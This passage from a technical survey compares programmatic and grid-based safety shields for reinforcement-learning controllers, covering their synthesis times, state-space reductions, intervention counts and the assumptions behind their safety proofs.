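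The number of unknowns in a polynomial certificate grows more slowly. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has one coefficient for each monomial of degree d or less, which makes

C(n + d, d) = (n + d)! / (n! · d!)

coefficients in total.

| Variables | Grid cells, 24 per axis | Coefficients, degree 4 | Coefficients, degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 576 | 15 | 45 |
| 4 | 331,776 | 70 | 495 |
| 6 | 191 million | 210 | 3,003 |
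| 8 | 110 billion | 495 | 12,870 |
| 16 | 1.2 × 10²² | 4,845 | 735,471 |

Doubling the number of variables squares the number of cells, but going from 8 variables to 16 at degree 4 only multiplies the number of coefficients in a certificate by about ten. A high degree makes certificates computationally demanding in large systems. Raising it from 4 to 8 adds 30 coefficients for a system with two variables and about 730,000 for one with 16.

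Memory use follows the same pattern. A table with one byte per cell, enough to mark any subset of eight actions as safe, takes up a third of a megabyte for four variables and 110 gigabytes for eight. A sum-of-squares solver needs memory mainly for the matrix W, which has a row and a column for every monomial of degree up to half the polynomial's degree. For a polynomial in 16 variables, W has 153 rows at degree 4 and 4,845 rows at degree 8, so the number of distinct entries rises from about 12,000 to 11.7 million.

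Running time depends on more than these counts. Setting up a game also requires working out where each cell can lead, which can be slow even for a single cell. A search for a certificate can fail and have to restart with a different program.

### Programs and certificates

In 2019, Zhu and colleagues built programmatic shields for 15 simulated systems with 2 to 18 variables, using linear programs and certificates of degree 4 or less. Synthesis took between 41 and 1,217 seconds on a desktop computer. In 12 of the 15 cases this was less time than they had needed to train the neural network. The table shows some of the results:

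| System | Variables | Programs in the shield | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 67 s |
| Pendulum, 23-degree limit | 2 | 3 | 1,107 s |
| Car suspension | 4 | 1 | 41 s |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 1 | 185 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 4 | 998 s |
| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | 4 | 609 s |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 1 | 1,217 s |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 618 s |

Synthesis took almost twice as long for the pendulum, which has two variables, as for the oscillator, which has 18. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why, but their other figures suggest a reason. In a separate experiment, finding a degree-4 certificate for a pendulum took 22.6 seconds. If each of the three certificates in the pendulum's shield took about as long, together they account for only about 70 of the 1,107 seconds. The rest probably went into fitting programs and failed attempts. After each failure,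 the synthesizer has to fit another program, which requires many more simulations and a query to the neural network at every step. Zhu and colleagues report that these queries took most of the synthesis time for several of the simpler systems.

The oscillator needed only one program. Its 18 variables make it look harder than it is, because 16 of them describe a filter that smooths the signal, and the safety rule limits only the filter's output.

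The number of variables still has some effect on synthesis time. All nine systems with at most four variables and a single program took 185 seconds or less, while the two largest systems, also with a single program, took at least 618 seconds. But a hard safety rule that forces the algorithm to combine several programs can add as much time as a dozen extra variables.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the degree of the certificate for three systems, with a limit of two hours:

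| System | Variables | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Timed out | 22.6 s | 23.6 s |
| Self-driving car | 4 | Timed out | 24 s | 25.1 s |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 172.9 s | 540.2 s | Timed out |

The degree-2 pendulum search presumably timed out after two hours because no polynomial that simple separates the safe states from the unsafe ones, however often the algorithm shrinks the region and tries again. The solver can handle each attempt almost instantly, since a degree-2 polynomial in two variables has only six coefficients. The degree-8 platoon search, by contrast, timed out because it had 735,471 coefficients to find.

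A higher degree also slows the system after synthesis, because the shield has to evaluate the polynomial at every step. For the self-driving car, going from degree 4 to degree 8 reduced interventions by only 4%, from 128,851 to 123,671, but raised the shield's running-time overhead from 7% to 27%. For the pendulum, it reduced interventions by 24% and raised the overhead by only one percentage point. The designer therefore has to choose the degree separately for each system, and synthesis with the wrong degree can take two hours without producing a shield.

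A change in the system or the rule requires a new shield. Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole on the cart, made the pendulum heavier or longer, and put an obstacle in front of the self-driving car. Synthesizing new shields for these four cases took between 239 and 581 seconds. The networks in this experiment were larger than the earlier ones, and each had taken at least 1,500 seconds to train.

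### Sampled and rigorous transitions

Finding the transitions can take most of the computation needed to build an automata-based shield on a grid. Brorholt and colleagues measured this in 2023 on their bouncing ball, whose state consists of its height and velocity. Every 0.1 seconds, the player decides whether to hit the ball, and a hit has an effect only if the ball is at least 4 metres up.

For each cell and each action, the computer has to list every cell where the ball could be 0.1 seconds later. Brorholt and colleagues did this by sampling, with an algorithm that places n evenly spaced points along each axis of the cell, simulates the system from every combination of them for one control period, and records the cells where the simulations end. With four points per axis, this takes 16 simulations per cell and action.

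Sampling can miss transitions even in a deterministic system. Suppose a system triples x at each step and the grid has cells of width 1. States in [0, 1) lead to [0, 3), which covers three cells. Two sample points, at 0 and just below 1, lead to 0 and just below 3, so the algorithm records the first and third cells and misses [1, 2). If that cell is unsafe, a dangerous action can be classified as safe in the game. Bounces make this more likely, since the states that reach the ground before the next decision may all lie in one corner of a cell.

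To measure how often the algorithm misses a transition, Brorholt and colleagues drew 100 million random states, simulated one step from each and checked whether the algorithm had recorded the transition. With three points per axis and cells no wider than 1, it had recorded more than 99% of them. They expect small errors to do little harm, because the grid already allows more behaviour than the system has. A missed transition changes the shield only if no recorded transition rules out the same action.

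The rigorous alternative was JuliaReach, a tool that computes an overestimate of all the states a system can reach:

| Method | Cells | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 2 points per axis | 900,000 | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found in testing |
| Sampling, 4 points per axis | 900,000 | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run found |
| Sampling, 4 points per axis | 3.6 million | 19 min | No unsafe run found |
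| Sampling, 16 points per axis | 3.6 million | 57 min | No unsafe run found |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 3.6 million | 24 h 30 min | No shield for the initial state |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 3.6 million | 41 h 5 min | Shield proved safe |

On the same grid, the rigorous method took about 130 times as long as sampling with four points per axis. With two actions and 3.6 million cells, it required 7.2 million JuliaReach reachability queries, averaging about 20 milliseconds each. Lowering the precision can't save much time, because doubling the time step overestimated the reachable states so much that the initial state appeared unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues say that the ball is a favourable case for JuliaReach, since its equations of motion are linear between bounces.

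The result concerns the computation needed for each cell. The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and sampling makes the total computation grow even faster because the number of sample points per cell also rises exponentially. With six variables, four points per axis require 4,096 simulations per cell, or about 780 billion for each action on a grid with 24 cells per axis. Of the five models tested, an industrial oil pump had the most dimensions and took the longest. Its grid had only 1.1 million cells, but synthesis took 32 minutes with two points per axis and 5 hours 23 minutes with four.

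Rigorous transitions take much less time to compute when the equations are simple. Corsi and colleagues computed guaranteed overestimates for a robot with three state variables and bounded disturbances in about two to ten minutes, depending on the grid. The robot's motion follows a short discrete-time formula with no bounces, so they didn't have to trace its path between decisions.

### Compressing the finished shield

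A grid-based shield is essentially a large table of permitted actions, which may not fit on the small computer inside a pump or a drone. *Uppaal Coshy* includes an algorithm that turns this table into a decision tree. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the velocity below 3?", that ends in a set of permitted actions.

The algorithm merges neighbouring cells into larger boxes. It starts with one cell and, where possible, extends it one step along one axis at a time. An extension is allowed only if every cell in the new box permits exactly the same actions, the new box doesn't overlap a finished one, and what remains of any box it cuts into is still a single box. When the box can't be extended along any axis, the algorithm stores it and moves on. The algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible tree, but the tree always permits exactly the same actions as the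 table.

| Model | Synthesis time | Cells | Compression time | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 218 s | 1,430,000 | 53 s | 2,972 |
| Voltage converter | 1,430 s | 136,800 | 21 s | 571 |
| Random walk | 82 s | 40,000 | 1.5 s | 60 |
| Water tank | 0.1 s | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 |

For the three larger models, the compressed shield has 240 to 670 times fewer entries. This reduction is possible because the permitted actions change only along a few boundaries. Half of the cells in the ball model describe a ball that has already stopped, and all of those are unsafe.

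Compression reduces the memory a shield needs when it runs, but not the memory or time needed to build it, since the tool must first construct and solve the full game. The converter took over six times as long as the ball, even though it had a tenth as many cells. Its behaviour is much more random, so the tool simulated every sample point 20 times instead of once.

### Leaving out variables

Alshiekh and colleagues expected that the grid could leave out some variables. If it can, Zhu and colleagues' objection to the size of finite abstractions is weaker. Zhu and colleagues put the limit for Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a related method, at about five variables.

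The cart and pole system has four variables: the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the cart's position and velocity. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024), the safety rule only requires the pole to stay within about 12 degrees of upright. Moving the cart too far from its starting point reduces the reward but isn't unsafe, so the shield needs only the two pole variables. Synthesizing it on a 30 by 30 grid took half a second. A grid with 30 cells along each of the four axes would have had 810,000 cells.

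Leaving out the cart's position and velocity is safe here because the equations for the pole don't contain them. A variable can be dropped safely if it isn't in the rule and doesn't affect, even indirectly, any variable that is. In Zhu and colleagues' version of the problem, the system is also unsafe if the cart moves more than 0.3 metres, so all four variables are needed.

Dropping the wrong variable can make a shield unsafe. *Uppaal Coshy* gives each omitted variable its initial value at the start of every simulation. This is harmless for the ball's cost counter, and for the clock that times the player's decisions, which is always zero when the player has to act. But if a designer left out the speed of the car ahead, the tool would compute every transition as if that car were driving at its initial speed.

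Pranger and Könighofer rely on the same principle in TempestPy, their shielding library released in June 2026. The library computes the risk of every action in every state of the user's reduced model once, before training, so the user can change the permitted risk later without recomputing. It also writes the model automatically for the grid worlds that come with it. They acknowledge that the tool is restricted to small state spaces because it stores every state individually. They plan to add symbolic methods, which represent large sets of states with a single formula.

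### Splitting one game into several

In a platoon of cars, every gap between two cars matters for safety, so no variable can be dropped as irrelevant. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) kept the games small by giving each car its own shield (*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*).

The example is a platoon of ten cars. The environment drives the front car, and learned policies drive the other nine. Once a second, each policy chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 metres per second squared, and every gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres. The platoon has 19 variables: ten velocities and nine gaps. With velocities in steps of 2 metres per second and gaps in whole metres, it has more than 10³² states. The shield for a single car uses only that car's velocity, the velocity of the car ahead and the gap between them, which gives about 51,000 states.

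Computing each shield separately fails for every car except the last one in the line. A car can't stop the one behind from running into it, and a crash leaves both cars standing still and out of control, so the car that was hit can no longer avoid the one in front. The opponent can therefore always win the game for that car alone.

The solution is to let each shield assume something that another shield guarantees. The last car has no car behind it, so its shield can be computed directly, and this shield guarantees that the last car never hits the one in front. The shield for the next car can then assume that nothing will hit it from behind, and the same step is repeated for each car further forward. Brorholt and colleagues prove that the shields together keep the platoon safe, and the cars don't need to communicate while driving. They report that this reduced synthesis time from hours to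 seconds.

The designer has to supply the guarantees, and the dependencies must not be circular. In a platoon, the right guarantee is obvious because human drivers make the same assumption. At a crossroads where each of four cars depends on what the others do, an order for computing the shields would be harder to find. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) split problems in a similar way in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, for agents that can't observe the full state. They compute shields for the parts in parallel, pass information between them, and report faster synthesis without a loss of effectiveness.

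Zhu and colleagues' objection therefore holds for a single grid over many variables. Their largest certificates have 16 and 18 variables, and no grid in these experiments comes close to that. The objection doesn't hold for large systems in general, because a designer can sometimes remove most of the variables or divide them among several games. Whether this is possible depends on how the variables influence one another, not just on how many there are.

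### Changing the coordinates

A grid can also need too many cells because its lines don't follow the system's motion. Brorholt and colleagues illustrate this with a point that circles the origin around a disc-shaped obstacle. Every path that starts outside the disc is safe, since the distance from the origin never changes. But in the game on a square grid with cells of width 1, the point can land anywhere in each cell it enters. It can therefore drift inwards over several steps until it hits the disc, so the algorithm deletes every cell.

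If the grid uses the angle and the distance from the origin instead, the point always stays in the same row of cells, so the algorithm deletes only the obstacle. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield computed in the new coordinates is also safe in the old ones.

In a test on a simulated satellite that has to avoid several obstacles, the new coordinates reduced the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and the computing time from 2 minutes 41 seconds to 10 seconds. The shield was also less restrictive around the central obstacle, where the square grid had ruled out a large safe area.

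For the bouncing ball, they replaced the height with the mechanical energy,

E = 9.81p + v²/2

for a ball of mass 1 at height p and velocity v. The energy stays constant while the ball is in the air and changes only when it bounces or the player hits it. A grid over energy and velocity needed 650 cells instead of 520,000, and the computation took 1.3 seconds. The choice of the second coordinate matters too. With energy and height, the algorithm marks every cell as unsafe, because these two numbers don't show whether the ball is rising or falling.

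Brorholt and colleagues compare the 1.3 seconds with the 19 minutes that the earlier experiments took on the grid with 3.6 million cells. The grid with 900,000 cells took 2 minutes 14 seconds, so a speed-up of about 100 is more realistic than one of nearly 900. *Uppaal Coshy* allows a cleaner comparison because it includes experiments on both versions of the ball. The change of coordinates reduced the grid from 1,430,000 cells to 1,300 and the synthesis time from 218 seconds to 5. After compression, the shield had 79 boxes instead of 2,972.

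Choosing these coordinates takes some of the same insight as finding a certificate. The Duffing oscillator's energy showed that one program was safe from every initial state, and the ball's energy makes a good grid axis, because each system can change its energy only in limited ways. A sum-of-squares solver can search for a suitable polynomial by itself, but the designer of a grid has to know the right quantity or find it by experiment.

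For the cart and pole, Brorholt and colleagues knew of no such quantity, so they derived the coordinates from a rough first computation. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells, the full algorithm deletes every cell. They stopped it after three rounds, fitted a cubic curve through the middle of the remaining region, and measured the angular velocity relative to that curve. The new coordinates reduced the number of cells needed from 900 to 400. This reduction is small, and they leave a general method for finding coordinates to future work.

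### Rules that change during the run

A robot in an unknown building discovers obstacles as it goes, so its safety rule keeps changing. Corsi and colleagues limit the computation to the area the robot can see, a square extending one unit in each direction. On their coarsest grid, this square has 400 cells, and any combination of them could contain obstacles, so preparing a shield for every combination would mean solving 2⁴⁰⁰ games.

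The method solves only 400 games in advance, one for an obstacle in each cell. When the robot sees several obstacles, the shield first permits only the actions that all the corresponding shields permit. This can leave a state with no permitted action, for example if one shield requires a left turn and another a right turn. The algorithm removes such states with the ordinary deletion procedure for safety games, which runs faster here because the precomputed shields have already ruled out most dangerous actions. The result is exactly the most permissive shield that the grid allows for the combined rule.

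Preparing the shields took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest, which has roughly four times as many cells. In 70 random navigation problems, updating the prepared shields was almost always faster than computing a new shield at every step, and the advantage grew with finer grids.

Because the robot can't see obstacles outside the visible square, the shield treats everything there as unsafe and permits only movements that can continue forever inside the square. If the view after a step leaves the new shield with no safe action, the robot keeps using the previous shield until a new one can take over. This is safe as long as the obstacles don't move, though the robot sometimes got stuck.

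The updates can take a few seconds, which may still be too slow for the robot in the experiment because it makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. A real robot would have to move more slowly, or use a coarser grid and accept a more cautious shield.

Programmatic shields have to be rebuilt when the rule changes, which took Zhu and colleagues several minutes each time. But their method can handle changes nobody foresaw, such as a heavier pendulum. The prepared shields cover only the obstacle positions on the list and would be invalid if the robot's dynamics changed.

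### Why times from different papers can't be ranked

None of these studies ran both kinds of shield on the same benchmark, so their times are not directly comparable, even where the systems have the same name. For the cart and pole, for example, the programmatic shield took 998 seconds and the grid-based one took half a second.

But the first problem has four safety-relevant variables, a limit on the cart's position and real-valued pushes, while the second has two safety-relevant variables, no cart limit for the shield to enforce, and only two possible pushes. Both sets of experiments also include a "satellite", but the one that took 160 seconds is a linear system that has to stay inside a rectangle, while the one that took 10 seconds has to steer around obstacles.

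The methods also do different work in the times reported. Zhu and colleagues spent 998 seconds to get a proof that covers every state in the invariant, under their model, whereas the half-second shield relies on sampled transitions. The grid-based method looks for as many safe states as the grid allows, while the programmatic one stops once it has covered the initial states. Zhu and colleagues' times also include queries to a neural network, which a safety game doesn't need.

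Even similar experiments by the same research group give different times. With cells of width 0.02, synthesizing a shield for the bouncing ball took 134 seconds in 2023 and 218 seconds in *Uppaal Coshy*, although the later experiment used fewer sample points per cell. The two programs cover slightly different ranges of height and velocity and run different simulators.

Published times also leave out the designer's work, such as realizing that energy is a good coordinate for the ball, choosing what each car in the platoon may assume, or finding out that degree 2 is too low for the pendulum. A fair test would give both methods the same equations, unsafe states, permitted actions and computer. It would also measure how much of the controllable set each shield keeps, because a method can save time by producing a more restrictive shield.

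## Simulation experiments on violations, interventions and lost performance

A shield that is quick to build may still override the policy so often that the system performs badly. Researchers test for this by running the shielded policy in simulation and recording how often the system breaks the safety rule, how often the shield intervenes, and how much reward or speed the system loses.

### Learning with an automata-based shield

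Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simulation in 2017, using policies that were still learning. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall. The larger world also had a moving opponent to avoid, and the smaller one had bombs on which the robot could stay for at most two steps in a row. Every violation carried a penalty, and only learners without a shield ever had negative rewards.

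The shielded learners also tended to learn faster, partly because they updated more estimates after each mistake. When the shield replaced an action, the learner updated its estimates for both the proposed action and its replacement. A learner that submitted a ranked list of three actions updated up to four estimates at once. In the larger world, the only learner that found the best route submitted three actions and received no punishment for rejected ones. The other shielded learners settled on worse routes.

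In another test, a neural network learned to drive a car clockwise around a block. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The car never crashed with the shield and the network learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. For the hot-water tank, two standard learning algorithms found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

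The last test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and kept it from surfacing without rescued divers while it still had enough oxygen. The submarine broke neither rule, and the shield didn't change the learner's performance. But the shield read its inputs directly from the simulator, while the network received only the screen image. A shield for a real submarine would have to rely on sensors.

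Alshiekh and colleagues present these results as reward curves and don't count interventions. The grid-world shields also used exact models of the environment, so those tests don't show how much a coarse abstraction reduces performance.

### Training with the shield or adding it later

In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues compared policies trained with a grid-based shield to policies given one only after training. They used five simulated systems and repeated the training and evaluation ten times, running 1,000 test episodes each time.

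One of the systems was cruise control, where a car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. When a shield added after training rejects an action, several safe replacements may remain, so Brorholt and colleagues tried four ways of choosing among them:

| When the policy gets the shield | How the shield picks a replacement | Cost | Average interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Policy chooses from the safe actions | 6,912 | – |
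| After training | At random | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| After training | To minimize interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| After training | To minimize cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| After training | By the policy's own preference | 11,493 | 14.6 |

Compared with random replacements, the best replacement rule reduced the cost by 5%, while training with the shield reduced it by 39%. Brorholt and colleagues explain that a policy trained without a shield may have learned an unsafe strategy, and the shield then blocks the actions that strategy depends on. A policy trained with the shield learns the best strategy the shield permits.

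The replacement rule that lost the least performance also caused the most interventions. A low number of interventions is therefore not a reliable sign of good performance, even for one policy on one system.

Brorholt and colleagues' pre-shields and post-shields differ in both position (before or after the policy chooses an action) and timing (during or after training), so their experiment cannot separate the two effects. The results of Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that timing matters more. Their grid-world shields corrected actions after the policy had chosen them, but during training, and the policies still learned faster. Pranger and Könighofer point out that correcting actions during training can bias what the policy learns, so position probably matters too.

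The policies without a shield had the lowest costs when the penalty for violations was small, but they broke the safety rules. Raising the penalty to as much as 1,000 reduced the violations but did not guarantee safety.

Later work is consistent with this. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a shield added at deployment may force the system into safe but suboptimal behaviour. Most such shields follow the principle of minimal interference, so they act only when the policy is about to do something unsafe. By then, better options may no longer be available. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a different, probabilistic type of shield on policies learned from a fixed set of recorded data. Shielding significantly improved the average of the worst 1% of outcomes, and with larger datasets the learner could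 still find near-optimal policies.

### Few interventions for a pendulum, thousands for an oscillator

In 2019, Zhu and colleagues tested their programmatic shields on already trained networks. They ran 1,000 simulations of 5,000 steps each for each of their 15 systems. In seven systems, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. In the other eight, the network alone failed between 8 and 371 times, and the shield prevented every failure. The table shows six of these eight. Its last two columns give the average number of steps to reach a steady state with the shielded network and with the backup program alone.

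| System | Variables | Failures without shield | Interventions | Extra running time | Steps, shielded network | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
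| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The pendulum's shield intervened about once for every failure it had to prevent, while the oscillator's shield intervened about 250 times per failure. The oscillator's interventions still affected only about 2% of all steps.

Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the high intervention counts to the networks. In the platoon of eight cars, the network often output another unsafe action in the step after a correction, so the shield corrected it several times before the cars reached a state that the network could handle. This shield intervened only in states that were unsafe.

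For the oscillator, they found that 74% of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision. The other 24,000 or so were unnecessary. They attribute these to the penalty for unsafe states used when fitting the backup program. When the network makes many unsafe decisions, this penalty outweighs the goal of imitating the network, and the resulting shield is more cautious.

A shield seems to intervene most when the network is badly suited to its task. The number of variables doesn't explain the difference between the pendulum and the oscillator. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier, the system still had only two variables, but the network failed 77 times and the new shield intervened 8,748 times, or more than 100 times per failure. Putting an obstacle in front of the self-driving car led to 203 failures and 108,320 interventions, while a longer pole on the cart led to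 only 3 failures and 8 interventions.

Repeated corrections also take time. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compared shielding with a method that repairs the system's safety certificate once for each new obstacle and then reuses the repaired certificate. Over 200 runs with one arrangement of obstacles, shielding took 573.2 seconds, while the repair method took 95.7, including the repair. The repair method also earned a higher average reward (54.59 against 51.30) and succeeded in every run, while shielding succeeded in 97%. Across the arrangements tested, the shield intervened between 241 and 1,354 times because it had to deal with the same obstacles again in every run.

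The last two columns of the table are evidence for keeping the network. The shielded network settled faster than the backup program in every system, and more than three times as fast for the self-driving car. But Zhu and colleagues don't report how fast the network settled without a shield, so their figures don't show how much the shield slows the network.

### Updating the shield during training

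Anderson and colleagues argued in 2020 that a fixed shield can hold back a policy that is still learning. The invariant belongs to one particular backup program, and the policy may never get to try behaviour that a different program would make safe. Anderson and colleagues therefore designed REVEL to replace both the program and the invariant during training. The user supplies a first program with an invariant that proves it safe, and REVEL then repeats three steps:

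1. It trains a network to imitate the current program.
2. It improves the network by reinforcement learning, with the current program and invariant as its shield.
3. It searches for a new program that imitates the improved, shielded policy, and proves the new program safe with a new invariant.

The system stays safe throughout, because the old shield remains in place until REVEL has proved the new one safe. REVEL never has to prove anything about the network.

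The new program consists of several linear rules, each for a different region of the state space. To refine it, REVEL splits a region in two and fits a separate rule to each half. To fit a rule, it first verifies a small range of coefficients around the current ones. It then adjusts the rule to imitate the policy more closely, moving the coefficients back into the verified range if they fall outside it. After many repetitions, the rule can end up far from where it started, even though REVEL verifies only a small range at a time.

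Anderson and colleagues also analysed how interventions affect learning. When the backup program acts, the result doesn't depend on the network's proposal, so the network learns nothing useful from that step. Under simplifying assumptions, including a convex cost function, they prove that the programs' average cost exceeds that of the best possible program by at most an amount of order

σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ

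Here T is the number of training rounds, σ measures the noise in the learning signal, β is its sampling bias, ε is the error in fitting the new program, and L is a constant that depends on the cost function. The last term contains ζ, an upper bound on the probability that the shield intervenes. This term shrinks if the shield intervenes less often, but not if training runs for more rounds.

The REVEL experiments covered ten simulated control problems, with five shield updates per training run and five runs per problem. REVEL's cost was lower than a fixed shield's on four of the ten problems, and much lower on two of those. The fixed shield was the hand-made one that REVEL started from, so the gain partly reflects how restrictive that first shield was.

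In one problem, a robot had to reach a goal on the far side of an obstacle. With the fixed shield, its path bent sharply where the shield took over, while REVEL's path was smooth. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the path cut through a corner of the obstacle.

For comparison, Anderson and colleagues trained policies without a shield, using a standard algorithm with a penalty for violations and one designed for safe learning. Policies from each algorithm broke the safety rules during training on eight of the ten problems. On a driving problem with noise, the two algorithms averaged about 1,130 and 8,526 violations per run, respectively. REVEL is meant to prevent these violations, but its proofs cover only a fixed number of steps from any state in the invariant.

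Updating the shield takes a lot of computing time. On eight of the ten problems, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its time on shield synthesis. In the slowest case, synthesis took 7.7 hours, while training the network took 1.2 hours. The other two problems had simple safety rules, and shield synthesis took 8% and 5% of the time.

### Replacing the invariant with a distance test

Shi and colleagues tried to reduce the computation that programmatic shields need at run time. Their tool, Aegis, computes the action that a linear backup program would take and uses it if it differs from the policy's action by more than a threshold λ. Aegis doesn't need to predict the next state or evaluate a polynomial.

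For a quadcopter with angle η and angular velocity ω, the backup action is −0.48η − 1.29ω, and the shield accepts any command within 0.59 of it. At η = 0.5 and ω = 0.2, the backup action is about −0.50, so the shield accepts commands between −1.09 and 0.09.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Shi and colleagues compared Aegis with the shields of Zhu and colleagues on eight systems, using the same policies for both. Without a shield, the policies broke the safety rules in an average of 79 out of 1,000 runs. With either shield, they never did. Aegis had the lower costs:

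| Average over eight systems | Zhu and colleagues | Aegis | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra running time | 2.76 s | 1.28 s | 2.2 times |
| Extra memory | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB | 3.9 times |
| Interventions in 1,000 runs | 473 | 313 | 1.5 times |

One version of the cart and pole accounts for almost two thirds of the total reduction in interventions. Aegis intervened 1,133 times on that system instead of 1,941. For a platoon of four cars, the counts were 17 and 18.

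The two shields don't offer the same guarantee, however. Shi and colleagues verify only the backup program, using a linear model that Aegis estimates from the system's inputs and outputs. They don't prove that the distance test is safe. Aegis chooses the threshold by running simulations and minimizing

log(V + 1) − N / (I + 1)

where V is the number of violations, N the number of necessary interventions and I the total number of interventions. The threshold is therefore tested but not proved. Shi and colleagues report an average of zero violations over ten repetitions of 1,000 runs. By itself, this rules out only failure rates above about 0.03% per run, at 95% confidence.

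The one-variable system x′ = 1.2x + u + d shows what a proof would require. If the backup program is u = −0.25x, a policy whose push stays within λ of the program's push has the same effect as an extra disturbance of up to λ. The invariant |x| ≤ 4 still holds only if

0.95 · 4 + 0.1 + λ ≤ 4

so λ can be at most 0.1. Suppose λ is 0.2, the policy always pushes 0.2 higher than the program, and the disturbance stays at +0.1. The state then rises past 4, where the program can't push any harder, and eventually past 6, where it is unsafe.

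A threshold of 0.1 is safe but very restrictive. At x = 0, the shield would allow only pushes between −0.1 and 0.1, whereas a shield that tests the next state against the invariant allows every push from −1 to 1.

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues used random thresholds. The systems broke their rules in an average of 117 out of 1,000 runs, more often than with no shield. This is probably because the backup program is safe only from certain states, and the distance test doesn't check whether the system is in one of them.

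Shi and colleagues also measured how much shielding slowed the policies, which Zhu and colleagues had not done. The policies needed an average of 13.3 steps to settle without a shield and 23.6 with Aegis. The backup program alone needed 25.1, so the shielded policies lost most of their advantage over it.

This loss is surprisingly large for a shield that intervened only about once in every three runs. Perhaps the runs that the shield saves from failure take a long time to settle, while without a shield those runs fail and are left out of the average. Shi and colleagues don't explain the loss, but describe the result as a trade-off between safety and stability.

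### What intervention counts show about permissiveness

Simulations can compare the permissiveness of two shields if the system, safety rule and policy are the same, as in the tests of Aegis. But simulations cover only the states that the policy visits. In the seven systems where Zhu and colleagues saw no interventions, a shield with a much smaller invariant might have done just as well. Brorholt and colleagues tested the safety of their shields with random actions because a trained policy may rarely take an action that the shield would need to override.

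Shi and colleagues call an intervention necessary if the system would otherwise have broken the rule, so even this label depends on the policy. For example, if the one-variable system is at 3.4 and the policy proposes no push, the shield with the program u = −0.25x blocks that action, but an ideal shield would allow it.

If the policy keeps doing nothing, the state grows to 4.08, 4.90, 5.88 and then 7.05, even without a disturbance, so the intervention counts as necessary, but the same intervention counts as unnecessary if the policy would have pushed hard at the next step. The minimal-interference theorem for automata-based shields avoids this dependence on the policy's later actions because its criterion is whether any controller could guarantee safety after the action.

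Intervention counts from different experiments are even harder to compare. In their main test, Zhu and colleagues counted 65 interventions for the pendulum with a degree-4 certificate. In a separate test that varied the degree, they counted 40,542 for a pendulum with a degree-4 certificate, and they don't explain the difference. A count also depends on how long each run lasts, how often the controller acts and how strict the safety rule is.

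None of these experiments tested a programmatic and an automata-based shield on the same task. The closest match is car following, which both Brorholt and colleagues and Anderson and colleagues simulated. In Brorholt and colleagues' version, the controller can only accelerate, brake or keep its speed. In Anderson and colleagues' version, it can choose any acceleration within a range, and the car in front accelerates at random. A difference in performance or interventions between the two could therefore come from either the task or the shield.

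## What the guarantees assume and how strong they are

The soundness proofs for both kinds of shield show that no violation ever occurs, whatever the policy does, if the model allows everything the real system can do and the run starts inside the certified set. This set is the winning region for an automata-based shield and the invariant for a programmatic one.

The computer proves only that the conclusion follows from the conditions. Whether the model really allows everything a pump or a car can do is a separate question. The proofs also rely on some smaller assumptions, and a more careful calculation can remove several of them:

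| Assumption about | Programmatic shield | Automata-based shield | Can a calculation remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Initial states lie in the invariant | Initial game state lies in the winning region | Yes, if the designer lists the right initial states |
| Physics | Equations of motion are correct | Abstraction allows every real move | No |
| Disturbances | Bounds are wide enough | Opponent's moves include all of them | No |
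| Time steps | Euler's method is accurate | Simulated moves are complete, if the tool uses simulation | Yes |
| Form of the equations | Taylor polynomials are accurate | None | Yes |
| Between steps | Nothing bad happens | Nothing bad happens | Yes |
| Arithmetic | Solver's rounding does no harm | None when solving the game | Yes |
| Sensors | Shield knows the exact state | Shield gets the right label | Partly, by planning for every state the system might be in |

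### Approximations in a program's proof

Zhu and colleagues predict the next state with Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant throughout a time step. They acknowledge in a footnote that this can be inaccurate for highly nonlinear systems and mention Runge–Kutta methods as a more precise alternative. But those methods also leave an error, which a proof must bound.

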